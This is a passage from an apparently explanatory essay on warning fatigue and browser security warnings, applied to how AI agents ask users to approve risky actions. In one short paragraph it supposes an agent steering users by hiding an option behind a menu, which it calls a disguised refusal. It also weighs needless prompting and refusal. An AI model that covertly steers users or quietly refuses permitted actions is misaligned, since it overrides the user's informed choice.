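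Herley adds that banks usually refunded stolen money, so customers had little of their own to lose. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Security experts tend to talk about the worst case, which for a rare attack is far worse than the average one, and to treat users' time as if it had no value. Each new rule looks harmless by itself, so the rules pile up and together take too much of users' time.

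The argument applies fairly directly to an agent's prompts. Before reading a prompt, a user can't know how risky this particular action is, only how often such prompts have mattered in the past. If one in 10,000 matters and a mistake costs £1,000, careful reading saves at most £0.10 on average, which is worth 30 seconds to someone who values their time at £12 an hour. If one in 100 matters, reading saves up to £10, which is worth 50 minutes. Clicking through without reading is therefore sensible for the first kind of prompt but an expensive mistake for the second. An agent that mixes the two kinds makes them look the same, so users who get used to clicking through the common prompts also click through the rare ones that matter more. If the agent asks only about doubtful actions, users have a reason to read its prompts.

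Herley grants that much security advice does some good, and he wants experts to offer advice that is worth the effort. His case has two weak points. First, he admits that data on actual harm were scarce, and his calculations rest on averages across whole populations. Second, an agent's user often has no bank to refund them. Nobody compensates a person for a deleted folder, so the user who clicks bears the losses that Herley could mostly set aside.

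It is also doubtful that people do these sums. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, gave online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each worker the chance, from 1% to 50%, that a simulated hacker would empty the account, and how much logging in with a code sent to their phone would reduce that risk. Using the codes took time, which the researchers valued at the workers' typical wage. In the first round, 48% of the 125 people who finished chose the option with the higher expected value, and in a second round 58% did.

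Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no choices right, so the first round gives little support to the idea that people weigh costs and benefits well. In that round, 33% of participants chose correctly at the lowest risk and 63% at the highest. The best predictor of a person's choice in the second round was their choice in the first. These results suggest that people respond somewhat to risk but mostly repeat their earlier choices. The participants had also seen the exact odds, which users facing an ordinary prompt never do. A few more useful prompts may therefore not be enough to regain the attention of someone who already clicks yes by habit.

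### Where to put the checks in a long task

Many agents carry out dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Confirming each step is tedious, and confirming only at the end may mean starting again. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of when to ask in between. They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and editing a picture. People nearly always dealt with errors in the same way:

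1. They confirmed, comparing the result with what they had wanted.
2. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to do differently.
4. The agent redid the work from that step on.

The model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for this cycle. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

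*T*[*i*, *j*] = *time to confirm* + P(no error) × *best time from j* + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (*time to diagnose, correct and redo* + *best time from m − 1*)

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. If all the steps since the last check were right, the user confirms and the agent moves on from *j*. If the first error was at step *m*, the user inspects each step up to *m* and corrects it, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the process continues from the last good step. "Best time" means the expected time with the best choice of next checkpoint, so the formula refers to itself. The program solves it by starting at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

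Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a five-step task in which the agent gets the steps right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The chance that the first error comes at step 2, for example, is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. All five steps go right only 32% of the time, so a user who checked only at the end would find a mistake in about two tasks out of three. In their schedule, once the user has verified step 1, the next checks come after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the agent does steps 4 and 5 without stopping between them.

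More reliable agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule checks almost every step when the agent gets at most 70% of steps right. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains.

The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The 14% saving was about 36 seconds per task, from 265 to 229. People spent more time confirming but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Even so, 77% of participants disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted the work.

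The conditions favoured checking. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the agent was set up to complete only about a third of tasks without one. With a better agent, checks would save less time, and people might look less carefully. Participants did not try obvious alternatives such as a check at every step or at regular intervals. Zhou and colleagues simulated randomly placed checks and found that, with the best number of them, tasks took only slightly longer than with the model's schedule. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks, and little from their exact position.

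The model also assumes that a user who checks a step always sees whether it is right. The authors' first study suggests otherwise, because people missed an error in five of its 40 trials.

A more serious limit is that the model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. That is reasonable for a shopping cart before payment, but not if step 6 of 16 permanently deletes a folder. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right, the fastest schedule has one check, at the end, when the folder is already gone. At that success rate (*p* = 0.01), a prompt before the deletion was worthwhile if users caught at least 3% of the bad deletions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

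## Experiments on how people stop noticing warnings

A mandatory prompt before a permanent deletion protects users only if they still notice it after dozens of routine prompts. They may stop noticing in large part because of habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, from protozoa to people. It helps animals save energy for things that matter by no longer reacting to harmless ones.

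A habituated response partly recovers after a break. Someone who has stopped reacting to one thing may also react weakly to something similar, even the first time they encounter it, which psychologists call generalisation.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain habituation with a neurobiological theory. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it, then automatically and unconsciously compares later stimuli with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention, and if they don't, attention returns. The model fades when the warning doesn't appear for a while, which is why attention recovers. Because the comparison is unconscious, telling users to try harder to pay attention is unlikely to be enough.

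A habituated person responds less to a repeated warning but still responds fully to something new, whereas a tired person responds less to everything. Careful experiments therefore include an unfamiliar image to check that people can still react.

### Attention in the brain and the eyes

Early studies mostly inferred habituation from people's behaviour. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. People habituated much less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

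People seem to get used to even alarming messages. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. The warnings produced more activity in several brain regions, including one that other studies link to the anticipation of bad events. But with repetition, activity in those regions fell about as much for warnings as for ordinary screens, while activity rose in a network associated with mind-wandering.

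Both studies lasted a single session, so they couldn't measure recovery. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, 20 warnings appeared four times in the same form. Another 20 appeared four times with a different treatment each time: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Participants had to rate how severe each warning was, so they had some reason to look.

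The average number of fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a single day, people made about a quarter of a fixation fewer each time a warning was repeated, a total drop of about 0.76 by the fourth showing. By the next day they had regained 0.37, roughly half of that drop. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

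Fifteen people is a normal sample for an imaging study, and a pilot had suggested that four would be enough to detect an effect this large. But the participants were all aged 19 to 29 and from one university, and they looked at 260 pictures a day while lying on their backs. The results are good evidence that attention falls and partly recovers, but they don't reliably show how fast this happens to an ordinary user at a desk.

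It is also unclear how much harm a fall in attention does. People need fewer glances to recognise a screen they have already read, and they lose nothing by skimming it if its content has not changed. Skimming becomes dangerous when a warning looks familiar but contains new information.

### Three weeks with an app store

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports the same five days of scans and a field experiment on behavior. The researchers built an Android app store and asked students to install, try and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Others would let the app delete the user's photos, charge their credit card, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data.

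The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky. The researchers had told them never to install an app that requested one, and warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part on at least seven days. They saw just under five warnings a day, more than a third of which involved risky permissions.

In one experiment, 55 students saw a warning that always looked the same, and 47 saw one that changed each time. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students who saw the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and those who saw the changing one rejected 76%. Because the researchers counted only risky apps, these percentages measure both how often students followed the warning and how often they caught a risky app.

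Students' odds of rejecting a risky app were also about twice as high after a break of at least a day, but this result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

Besides habituation, the decline may have occurred because students learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, or because they grew impatient with the task. Those explanations apply to both groups, so the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups is good evidence that the warning's appearance matters. The 11-point fall among students with the changing warning is harder to interpret.

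That fall also suggests that variety only delays the problem. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% if the warning looked the same and 1.2% if it changed. At that rate, the rejection rate for the changing warning would fall to 55% after about six weeks. This is an extrapolation, since nobody followed the students for that long. The researchers had also prepared 16 designs and introduced four every four days, so the students had barely run out of new ones when the experiment ended. In the scanner, four designs kept their advantage despite hundreds of showings, but that result covers only a week.

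More striking variations might hold people's attention for longer, but they might also annoy people. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, says in BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) that the trick is to vary warnings enough that people pay attention "without being annoyed".

### How habituation spreads

An agent sends many more routine messages than warnings, so it matters whether people who tune out the routine messages also tune out the warnings. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 online workers, who classified pictures of Batman on web pages as photographs or cartoons. After each picture, a box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. A browser security warning replaced this box after the first picture for half the workers and after the fifteenth for the other half, who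 had by then dismissed 14 boxes.

The warning that looked most like the score box was a request to share the user's location. About 25% of workers accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after 14 score boxes. For a similar-looking request to install a browser add-on, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%. Two messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, showed no such rise. Averaged over all four warnings, workers moved the mouse about 37% faster when the warning came late.

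Some workers saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. They dismissed it no faster after 14 score boxes than at the start, so tiredness probably wasn't the cause. Vance, Eargle and colleagues acknowledge that people might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Another difficulty is that the four warnings differed in content as well as appearance, and that only about 3% of people agreed to save the program even when the question came first. The experiment is fairly good evidence that habituation to a routine box can spread to a warning, but weaker evidence that resemblance determines how far it spreads.

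Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point with three further experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, in a later paper also called *The Fog of Warnings*. They found that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, so people may be deeply habituated to a warning they have never seen before. Because the process is unconscious, this may happen even to someone who can tell the two apart when asked. Making warnings look different reduced the effect, and so did requiring a different action to answer them. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues explain why the action might matter. People learn a routine for dismissing boxes as well as what they look like, so a slider may interrupt someone who would have clicked a button without thinking.

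A much larger field experiment found something similar years earlier. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent box. The more the box looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Acceptance fell when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more willing to agree.

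Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They didn't control how many agreements each person had seen, so this explanation is an inference. Whatever the cause, if a change in presentation turns some people's no into a yes, those people weren't deciding on the substance of the request, which is a problem for anyone who treats a click as consent.

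### Making people handle the decisive text

A designer can block the risky button until the user has dealt with the important text, instead of varying the whole warning. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this. Some made the user wait while the text appeared or was highlighted, and others made the user move the mouse across the text or retype it.

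In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games saw a dialog box asking to install software. The box named the publisher as Microsoft for some and "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the o's, for others. Nearly all the designs that delayed access to the install button made people significantly better at installing the real software and avoiding the fake.

Even with the most demanding design, which made people retype the false name before they could install, 31 of 96 people went ahead. Of those 31, 23 could later pick the false name out of a list, so they had noticed it and installed the software anyway. The design drew their attention to the name but didn't explain what it implied. In pilot tests, people who noticed the false name and still installed the software often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

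Another experiment tested the designs on people who had good reason to stop reading. The researchers asked 872 workers to dismiss the same box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the box counted how many they had dismissed. Halfway through, for most of the groups, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With an ordinary box, 14% of people did so the first time they could. With yellow text on a black background, 15% did. With the designs that held back the button, between 44% and 74% did, and retyping had the highest rate.

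Everyone in that experiment had already seen many boxes, so it couldn't show how much attention they had lost. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions, from a single box to 150 seconds of them. With an ordinary box, the share of people who noticed the change fell to a third with more repetitions. It also fell with some of the designs that only made people wait. The two designs that stayed effective despite repetition made people sweep the mouse across the text or retype it.

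These designs slow people down. The first sweep took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn how to do it, but later ones took under five seconds. Retyping stayed slow even with practice.

Making people retype a request can also put them off harmless actions. When a game asked for permission to store a cookie, 47 of 82 people agreed when shown an ordinary box, but only 7 of 30 agreed when they had to retype the request. If those groups were otherwise alike, retyping stopped about 59% of the people who would have agreed. In the previous section's folder example, if the same share of users dropped a deletion they wanted, worth £20 to them, the lost benefit would average about £11.70 per request, more than the £10 expected loss from deleting without asking. The real loss is probably much lower, since someone who has asked for a deletion cares more about it than a paid reviewer cares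 about a game. But the risk of losing wanted actions is a good reason to save retyping for actions that are both dangerous and rare.

In the repetition experiments, people who missed the change lost only the chance to finish early. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, added a financial penalty in a study of 1,236 online workers. Workers earned a small bonus for clicking through a harmless box and lost everything they had earned so far if they clicked through a real warning. They heeded more warnings when they had money at stake, and a larger bonus had a greater effect. Losing the bonus for the first time also made them more careful, at least for a while. As in the earlier experiments, repetition weakened people's responses and the mouse sweep helped. So habituation may be automatic, but incentives can change its effect on behaviour, which gives some support to Herley's view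 that people pay attention when it is worth their while. However, responding to the boxes was the workers' main task, whereas an agent's user is usually trying to get something else done.

### Warnings that look like chat

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so their lessons for agents are inferences. Many agents show warnings in the same column and typeface as progress reports, and users answer both in the same way. If habituation spreads as it did from the score boxes, a user who has skimmed 30 progress reports will be less likely to notice that the next message is a warning about a week without home insurance. This may be true even if the agent has never given a warning before.

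The app store experiment suggests that phrasing every warning differently, as a language model can, may not solve the problem. The "unchanging" warning kept the same look but listed different permissions for each app, and adherence still fell to 55%. People who have stopped reading probably don't notice new words in a warning that looks the same.

A serious warning should therefore have an appearance and a response method that the agent uses for nothing else. If a red panel also announces finished downloads, users will soon be as used to it as they are to the chat. Spacing warnings out should also help, since people's attention to them recovers between days, but an agent that asks for approval 50 times in an afternoon leaves little time for that recovery.

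For the few actions that justify the extra effort, the agent can require the user to enter the decisive fact. Before cancelling the home insurance, for example, it could ask them to type the number of days the house will be uncovered. This should work best when the fact alone reveals the mistake, as the name of the wrong folder does. A user who types "7" has read the number but may still believe that the new insurer will pay for a burst pipe on the 11th, much as the people who spotted "Miicr0s0ft" trusted their antivirus software.

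## Browser warnings in the field: usage data and redesigns

Browser usage data show how people treat warnings outside the laboratory. A browser that suspects a page is dangerous stops, states the risk, and opens the page if the user insists, as a warn-then-comply agent would. Laboratory studies had suggested that such warnings were nearly useless. In the studies that Akhawe and Felt review, between about half and all of the participants clicked through certificate warnings. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Data from ordinary browsing avoid this influence but don't show what people were thinking.

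### What the warnings tell people

Browsers show malware and phishing warnings when someone tries to visit a page on Google's list of dangerous sites. A malware warning means the page may infect the visitor's computer, which can happen as soon as the page loads. A phishing warning means the site may try to trick people into giving away passwords or other secrets. The list includes some legitimate sites that attackers have broken into.

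A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure. Before sending anything private, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document in which a trusted organisation vouches for the site's identity. The check fails if somebody between the user and the site is impersonating it, such as a thief on a café's wifi or a government that controls the network. It also fails if the site's owner let the certificate expire, set up the server badly, or issued the certificate themselves rather than getting it from a recognised authority. Wifi log-in pages can cause the same error. The browser usually can't distinguish these harmless faults from an attack, so it warns about all of them. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning.

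### What people did with 25 million warnings

Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The data came from users whose browsers sent statistics to Mozilla or Google. These were the click-through rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

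People turned back at more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, far more often than laboratory studies had suggested. Firefox's figures for certificate warnings are less reliable than Chrome's because they come from 10,976 warnings shown to people testing an early version of the browser, while Chrome's come from 16.7 million.

Chrome's certificate warning named the fault. People went ahead 81.8% of the time when Chrome didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, 62.8% when the certificate belonged to a different address, and 57.4% when it had expired. Akhawe and Felt take these differences as a sign that some users read the warning. But unrecognised issuers may simply be common on unimportant sites, where people would go ahead whatever the message. Akhawe and Felt reject this explanation because Firefox's rates hardly varied, with 78% to 88% of people confirming in its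 last dialog box across the different faults. However, people saw that box only after clicking twice to get past the warning. If the site's importance mattered, it had probably affected their decision by then, so the comparison is weak evidence against that explanation.

Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People were also quickest when the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, which was the most common fault and the one they overrode most often. Either habituation or experience could explain this pattern. Chrome showed the warning again when people returned to a site, so someone who had already dismissed it many times for their employer's badly configured server could recognise it quickly.

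Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Malware is rare on Linux, so ignoring a malware warning there might make sense, but Linux doesn't protect users from phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident, be more curious, or resent the advice. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that an expert who says yes has thought about the particular risk.

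Other users had clearly thought about the warning. The last dialog box in Firefox's warning sequence had an option, ticked by default, to remember the exception permanently, and people unticked it 21.3% of the time. Users who untick it and then proceed are accepting a risk while trying to limit it. The click-through rate doesn't distinguish them from people who clicked by reflex.

### How the same behaviour can score 50% or 90%

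Users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Much of this difference may come from what each browser counted, rather than from Firefox users being more careful.

When a user overrode a certificate warning, Firefox by default remembered the exception permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and overrides one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and overrides nine, a rate of 90%, although she has taken the same risks.

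Chrome also prevented users from bypassing 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox. It had a built-in list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, for which it required a valid certificate. Akhawe and Felt left these warnings out of the click-through rates, but people are probably most careful on these sites. If Chrome had allowed overrides there and everyone had turned back, its rate would have fallen from 70% to about 56%. Blocking overrides can therefore raise a browser's click-through rate even when it protects people better.

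An even larger distortion came from warnings inside frames, small windows that show one web page within another. Firefox's click-through rate for certificate warnings was 4.3% when Akhawe and Felt included these, and 33.0% when they counted only warnings that filled the whole tab. The lower figure counts anyone who never noticed a framed warning as having heeded it.

The approval rates of AI agents are hard to compare for the same reasons. An agent that remembers a user's approval will tend to have a lower approval rate than one that keeps asking, even if their users want the same things. An agent that refuses the most dangerous actions will tend to have a higher approval rate than one that asks about them, because users would have been most likely to reject those actions.

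### Copying Firefox's warning into Chrome

The number of clicks may not explain the gap in click-through rates for certificate warnings, although Firefox users had to click three times to get past one and Chrome users only once. People clicked through Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. About 85% of the people who reached the third click on Firefox's certificate warning went through with it.

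In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the effect of the warning's design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. For ten days in August 2013, they showed randomly chosen Chrome users either the normal certificate warning or one of six experimental ones and recorded 130,754 responses.

Three of the six designs added a picture to Chrome's own warning: a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light. Other research had found that people behave more responsibly near images of watching eyes, but these pictures changed the normal click-through rate of 67.9% by at most 1.4 percentage points. The other three designs were versions of Firefox's warning, and all had rates of about 56%. Removing the human figure or redrawing the warning in Google's house style made no difference. These versions took two clicks to bypass,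 and 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second.

The copied warning therefore accounts for 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Felt and colleagues estimate that Firefox's final dialog box, which they didn't copy, might account for another eight. On those figures, design explains between a third and a half of the gap.

Most people seem to make up their minds before the first click. A second click makes them repeat the decision without giving them any new reason to reconsider. Firefox's last dialog box, which contained more information, turned back about 15% of people, so the content of an extra step may matter more than the click. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" after every yes will probably annoy its users without catching many mistakes.

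### Making the safe choice easier

A year later, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They wanted users to know that the threat came from the network rather than the website, which of their data were at risk, and how likely a false alarm was. Failing that, they wanted people at least to turn back.

Felt and colleagues removed the technical terms and cut the reading level from 11th grade to between sixth and seventh. The new text said that the connection was not private and that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They then used 7,537 one-question surveys to compare it with the text of four existing warnings.

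When asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, 49% of people who saw the new text chose "A hacker might read your email", compared with 38% of those who saw Chrome's old text. But the only other answer was that the computer might get malware, so guessing would have done as well. For a bank's website, only 18% correctly said that bank statements were at risk, the same as with the old text. About two-thirds thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. People rated an attack as more likely to expose their bank balance than the films they had watched, whichever browser's text they saw.

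The new design had much more effect than the new words. It gave the safe choice a bright blue button and reduced the unsafe one to a grey link, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design". In a field experiment, they tested the words and the design separately:

| Warning | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
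| New text, new design | 58.3% |

After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to be the main explanation. In the experiment, the clearer text had added about one percentage point and the design about 26.

### Is it fair to steer people who don't understand?

The new warning left the decision to the user, so it was not a refusal. The old layout wasn't neutral either, since two equally prominent buttons suit someone in a hurry to reach the page. A soft paternalist could defend some steering of people who don't understand the danger. Felt and colleagues reason similarly. They prefer that people understand the warning, and settle for adherence when that fails.

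But the design also affects people who have a good reason to go ahead. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks, so they don't know how many of the additional people who turned back avoided an attacker and how many merely lost access to a harmless page.

A prompt design that pushes everyone toward "no" equally is a partial refusal. In the earlier folder example, an unwanted deletion costs the user £1,000 and a wanted one is worth £20. Suppose a new layout makes an extra 25% of users say no, whether or not they want the deletion. If one deletion in 100 is unwanted, the layout prevents an average of £2.50 of harm per request but loses £4.95 in wanted deletions. It helps only if more than about 2% of deletions are unwanted, which is also the point at which refusing outright becomes better than complying silently. The prompt can do better only if it stops unwanted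 deletions more often than wanted ones, which requires users to understand something about the action.

Hiding the link to proceed is also harder to defend than highlighting the option to go back, because some people will miss the grey link and conclude that they have no choice. Felt and colleagues say they want to convince users, not trick them, and they watched Chrome's help forum for complaints from people who couldn't find the link. They saw none, but this is weak reassurance, because someone who thinks a page is unavailable has little reason to complain about the warning.

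For the insurance policy, an agent could fairly show "Wait until the 15th" as a coloured button and "Cancel today" as a plain one beside it, since both choices are visible and the user can see which one the agent recommends. If the agent put "Cancel today" behind a menu, it would be trying to get the result of a refusal without admitting to one. Steering also doesn't help the people who still say yes. After the redesign, users still clicked through about 38% of Chrome's warnings, and there is little reason to think that those users understood the risk any better than before.

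### Why people go ahead

Malware warnings are nearly always right, yet some people ignore them. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) suspected that people trust familiar sites more than they trust the browser. In 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014, people clicked through 25.4% of the time if the site was in their browsing history and 13.1% if it wasn't. The rate for new sites was fairly steady, but the rate for familiar sites ranged from about 16% to 54% depending on the day, which familiarity alone can't explain.

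The researchers also showed online workers pictures of malware warnings and asked what they would do. In the simplest version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube, but only 3% said they would continue to an unfamiliar blog. Many explained that they used YouTube all the time and had never caught anything from it, so the warning was probably a mistake. These explanations are more useful than the 37%, which shouldn't be taken as a forecast of behaviour because nobody's computer was at risk. People who click through for this reason are making the same kind of mistake as Conly's antifreeze drinker. Attackers can break into a reputable site at any time, and a clean record is poor evidence that they haven't just done so.

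General information didn't correct the mistake. In one version of the survey, participants could open Google's security guide or a page of technical details before deciding. Those who did were as likely to continue past the warning as everyone else. One participant wanted to know "specifically why the warning was brought up for the particular site". An agent can often give such a reason, for example by quoting the line in the insurer's email that gives the new policy's start date.

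Almuhimedi and colleagues give two reasons for Google to let users override even reliable warnings, rather than simply block the pages. A determined user might turn the protection off altogether and be exposed on every later visit to any site. Or they might open the page in another browser that doesn't block it, perhaps without realising that the danger is the same. These practical arguments for a soft stop don't depend on valuing autonomy. They apply to agents to the extent that users can easily switch to a less careful one, or do the job themselves without seeing the warning.

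In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning and asked why they had heeded or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single failing, such as habituation, stood out as the main cause of bad decisions.

This seems to conflict with the brain and eye-tracking evidence that attention falls quickly when a warning is repeated. The conflict may be partly because people are bad at reporting a process they aren't conscious of. How often people see warnings probably matters too. In the statistics that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues collected, most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which leaves plenty of time for attention to recover.

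### How long a yes should last

Browsers can show fewer warnings by remembering the user's answer. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) studied how long Chrome should remember a decision to override a certificate warning. People who use a harmless but badly configured site keep seeing the same false alarm if the decision expires too soon, but one careless click can leave someone exposed to an attacker indefinitely if it never expires.

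Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies and analysed 1.6 million warnings. They measured adherence and "regret", defined as how often people who had overridden a warning heeded it when it came back.

| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
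| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

When Chrome remembered a user's decision to bypass a warning for longer, both adherence and regret rose. Weinberger and Felt were willing to accept an increase in regret of up to five percentage points, so they chose one week, which Chrome adopted in September 2015. Afterwards, adherence among ordinary users was about 72% and regret about 18%.

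Adherence can rise under a longer policy even if nobody makes a different decision, because remembering an override removes a warning that the user would probably have overridden again. Under the shortest policy, people heeded about 56 of every 100 warnings. If the three-month policy had merely removed 25 of the 44 they overrode, adherence would have risen to 75%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people paid more attention to the warnings that remained. Weinberger and Felt hope that this will happen over time, as people see fewer false alarms. Even if it doesn't, the longer policy spares users many pointless interruptions.

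The results also help explain the gap between the browsers in 2013. Chrome's adherence rate could have been higher or lower than Firefox's depending only on how long Chrome stored overrides.

Regret is an imperfect measure too. Weinberger and Felt mention a user who turns back from a warning only because her dog distracted her. The rise may also be partly because people have more time to lose interest in a site over three months than over a day. But if people do change their minds, a permanent yes removes the later warning at which they would have turned back.

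Besides setting an expiry date, Chrome tied each saved exception to one site and one certificate, so an attacker who later used a different certificate would trigger a new warning. If the site ever presented a valid certificate, Chrome deleted the exception, because the earlier error might have been an attack that had since ended. Users could also revoke an exception with a button or by clearing their browsing history.

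These rules would suit agents. If a user lets an agent delete last month's temporary files without asking, that approval should cover the same folder next month, but not another folder, or the same one after someone has started keeping photographs in it. The agent should also make approvals easy to see and withdraw, because people are unlikely to keep track of them. Several months after Chrome adopted the one-week policy, few of the people Weinberger and Felt surveyed could say what it was. About half wanted Chrome to remember an override only while they were using the site.

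### Chrome and unencrypted sites in 2026

Chrome now also warns users and waits for their answer before it opens a public website that has no encryption. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (October 2026) announced that this had become the default for all users. Previously, Chrome opened the page and put the words "Not Secure" next to its address. People often failed to notice the label. It never appeared when an unencrypted page instantly forwarded the visitor to another site, and otherwise it appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

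The change was practical only because most of the web had already adopted encryption. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of pages Chrome loads over an encrypted connection rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Warning about every remaining unencrypted page would still have interrupted people far too often, so Chrome tries an encrypted connection first and warns only if that fails. It exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because only an attacker on the same local network could exploit them.

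Chrome also avoids repeating the warning. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, a guide from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that once a user agrees to continue to a site, the browser doesn't warn them about it again for 15 days, and each visit restarts that period. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The warnings were rarer by the launch. According to Google's figures for desktop users, reported by Oberoi (2026) in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, nearly 95% see none in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Users can also turn the warnings off.

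Those figures measure how often people see the warning, and people can still ignore a rare warning. Under the renewal rule, someone who visits an unencrypted site every week may see the warning only once, so a careless approval could last for years. This is reasonable in one respect, since the site is unencrypted every time and a second warning would add no new information about it. But the danger also depends on the network, and an approval given at home seems to carry over to an airport's wifi, where interception is a greater worry.

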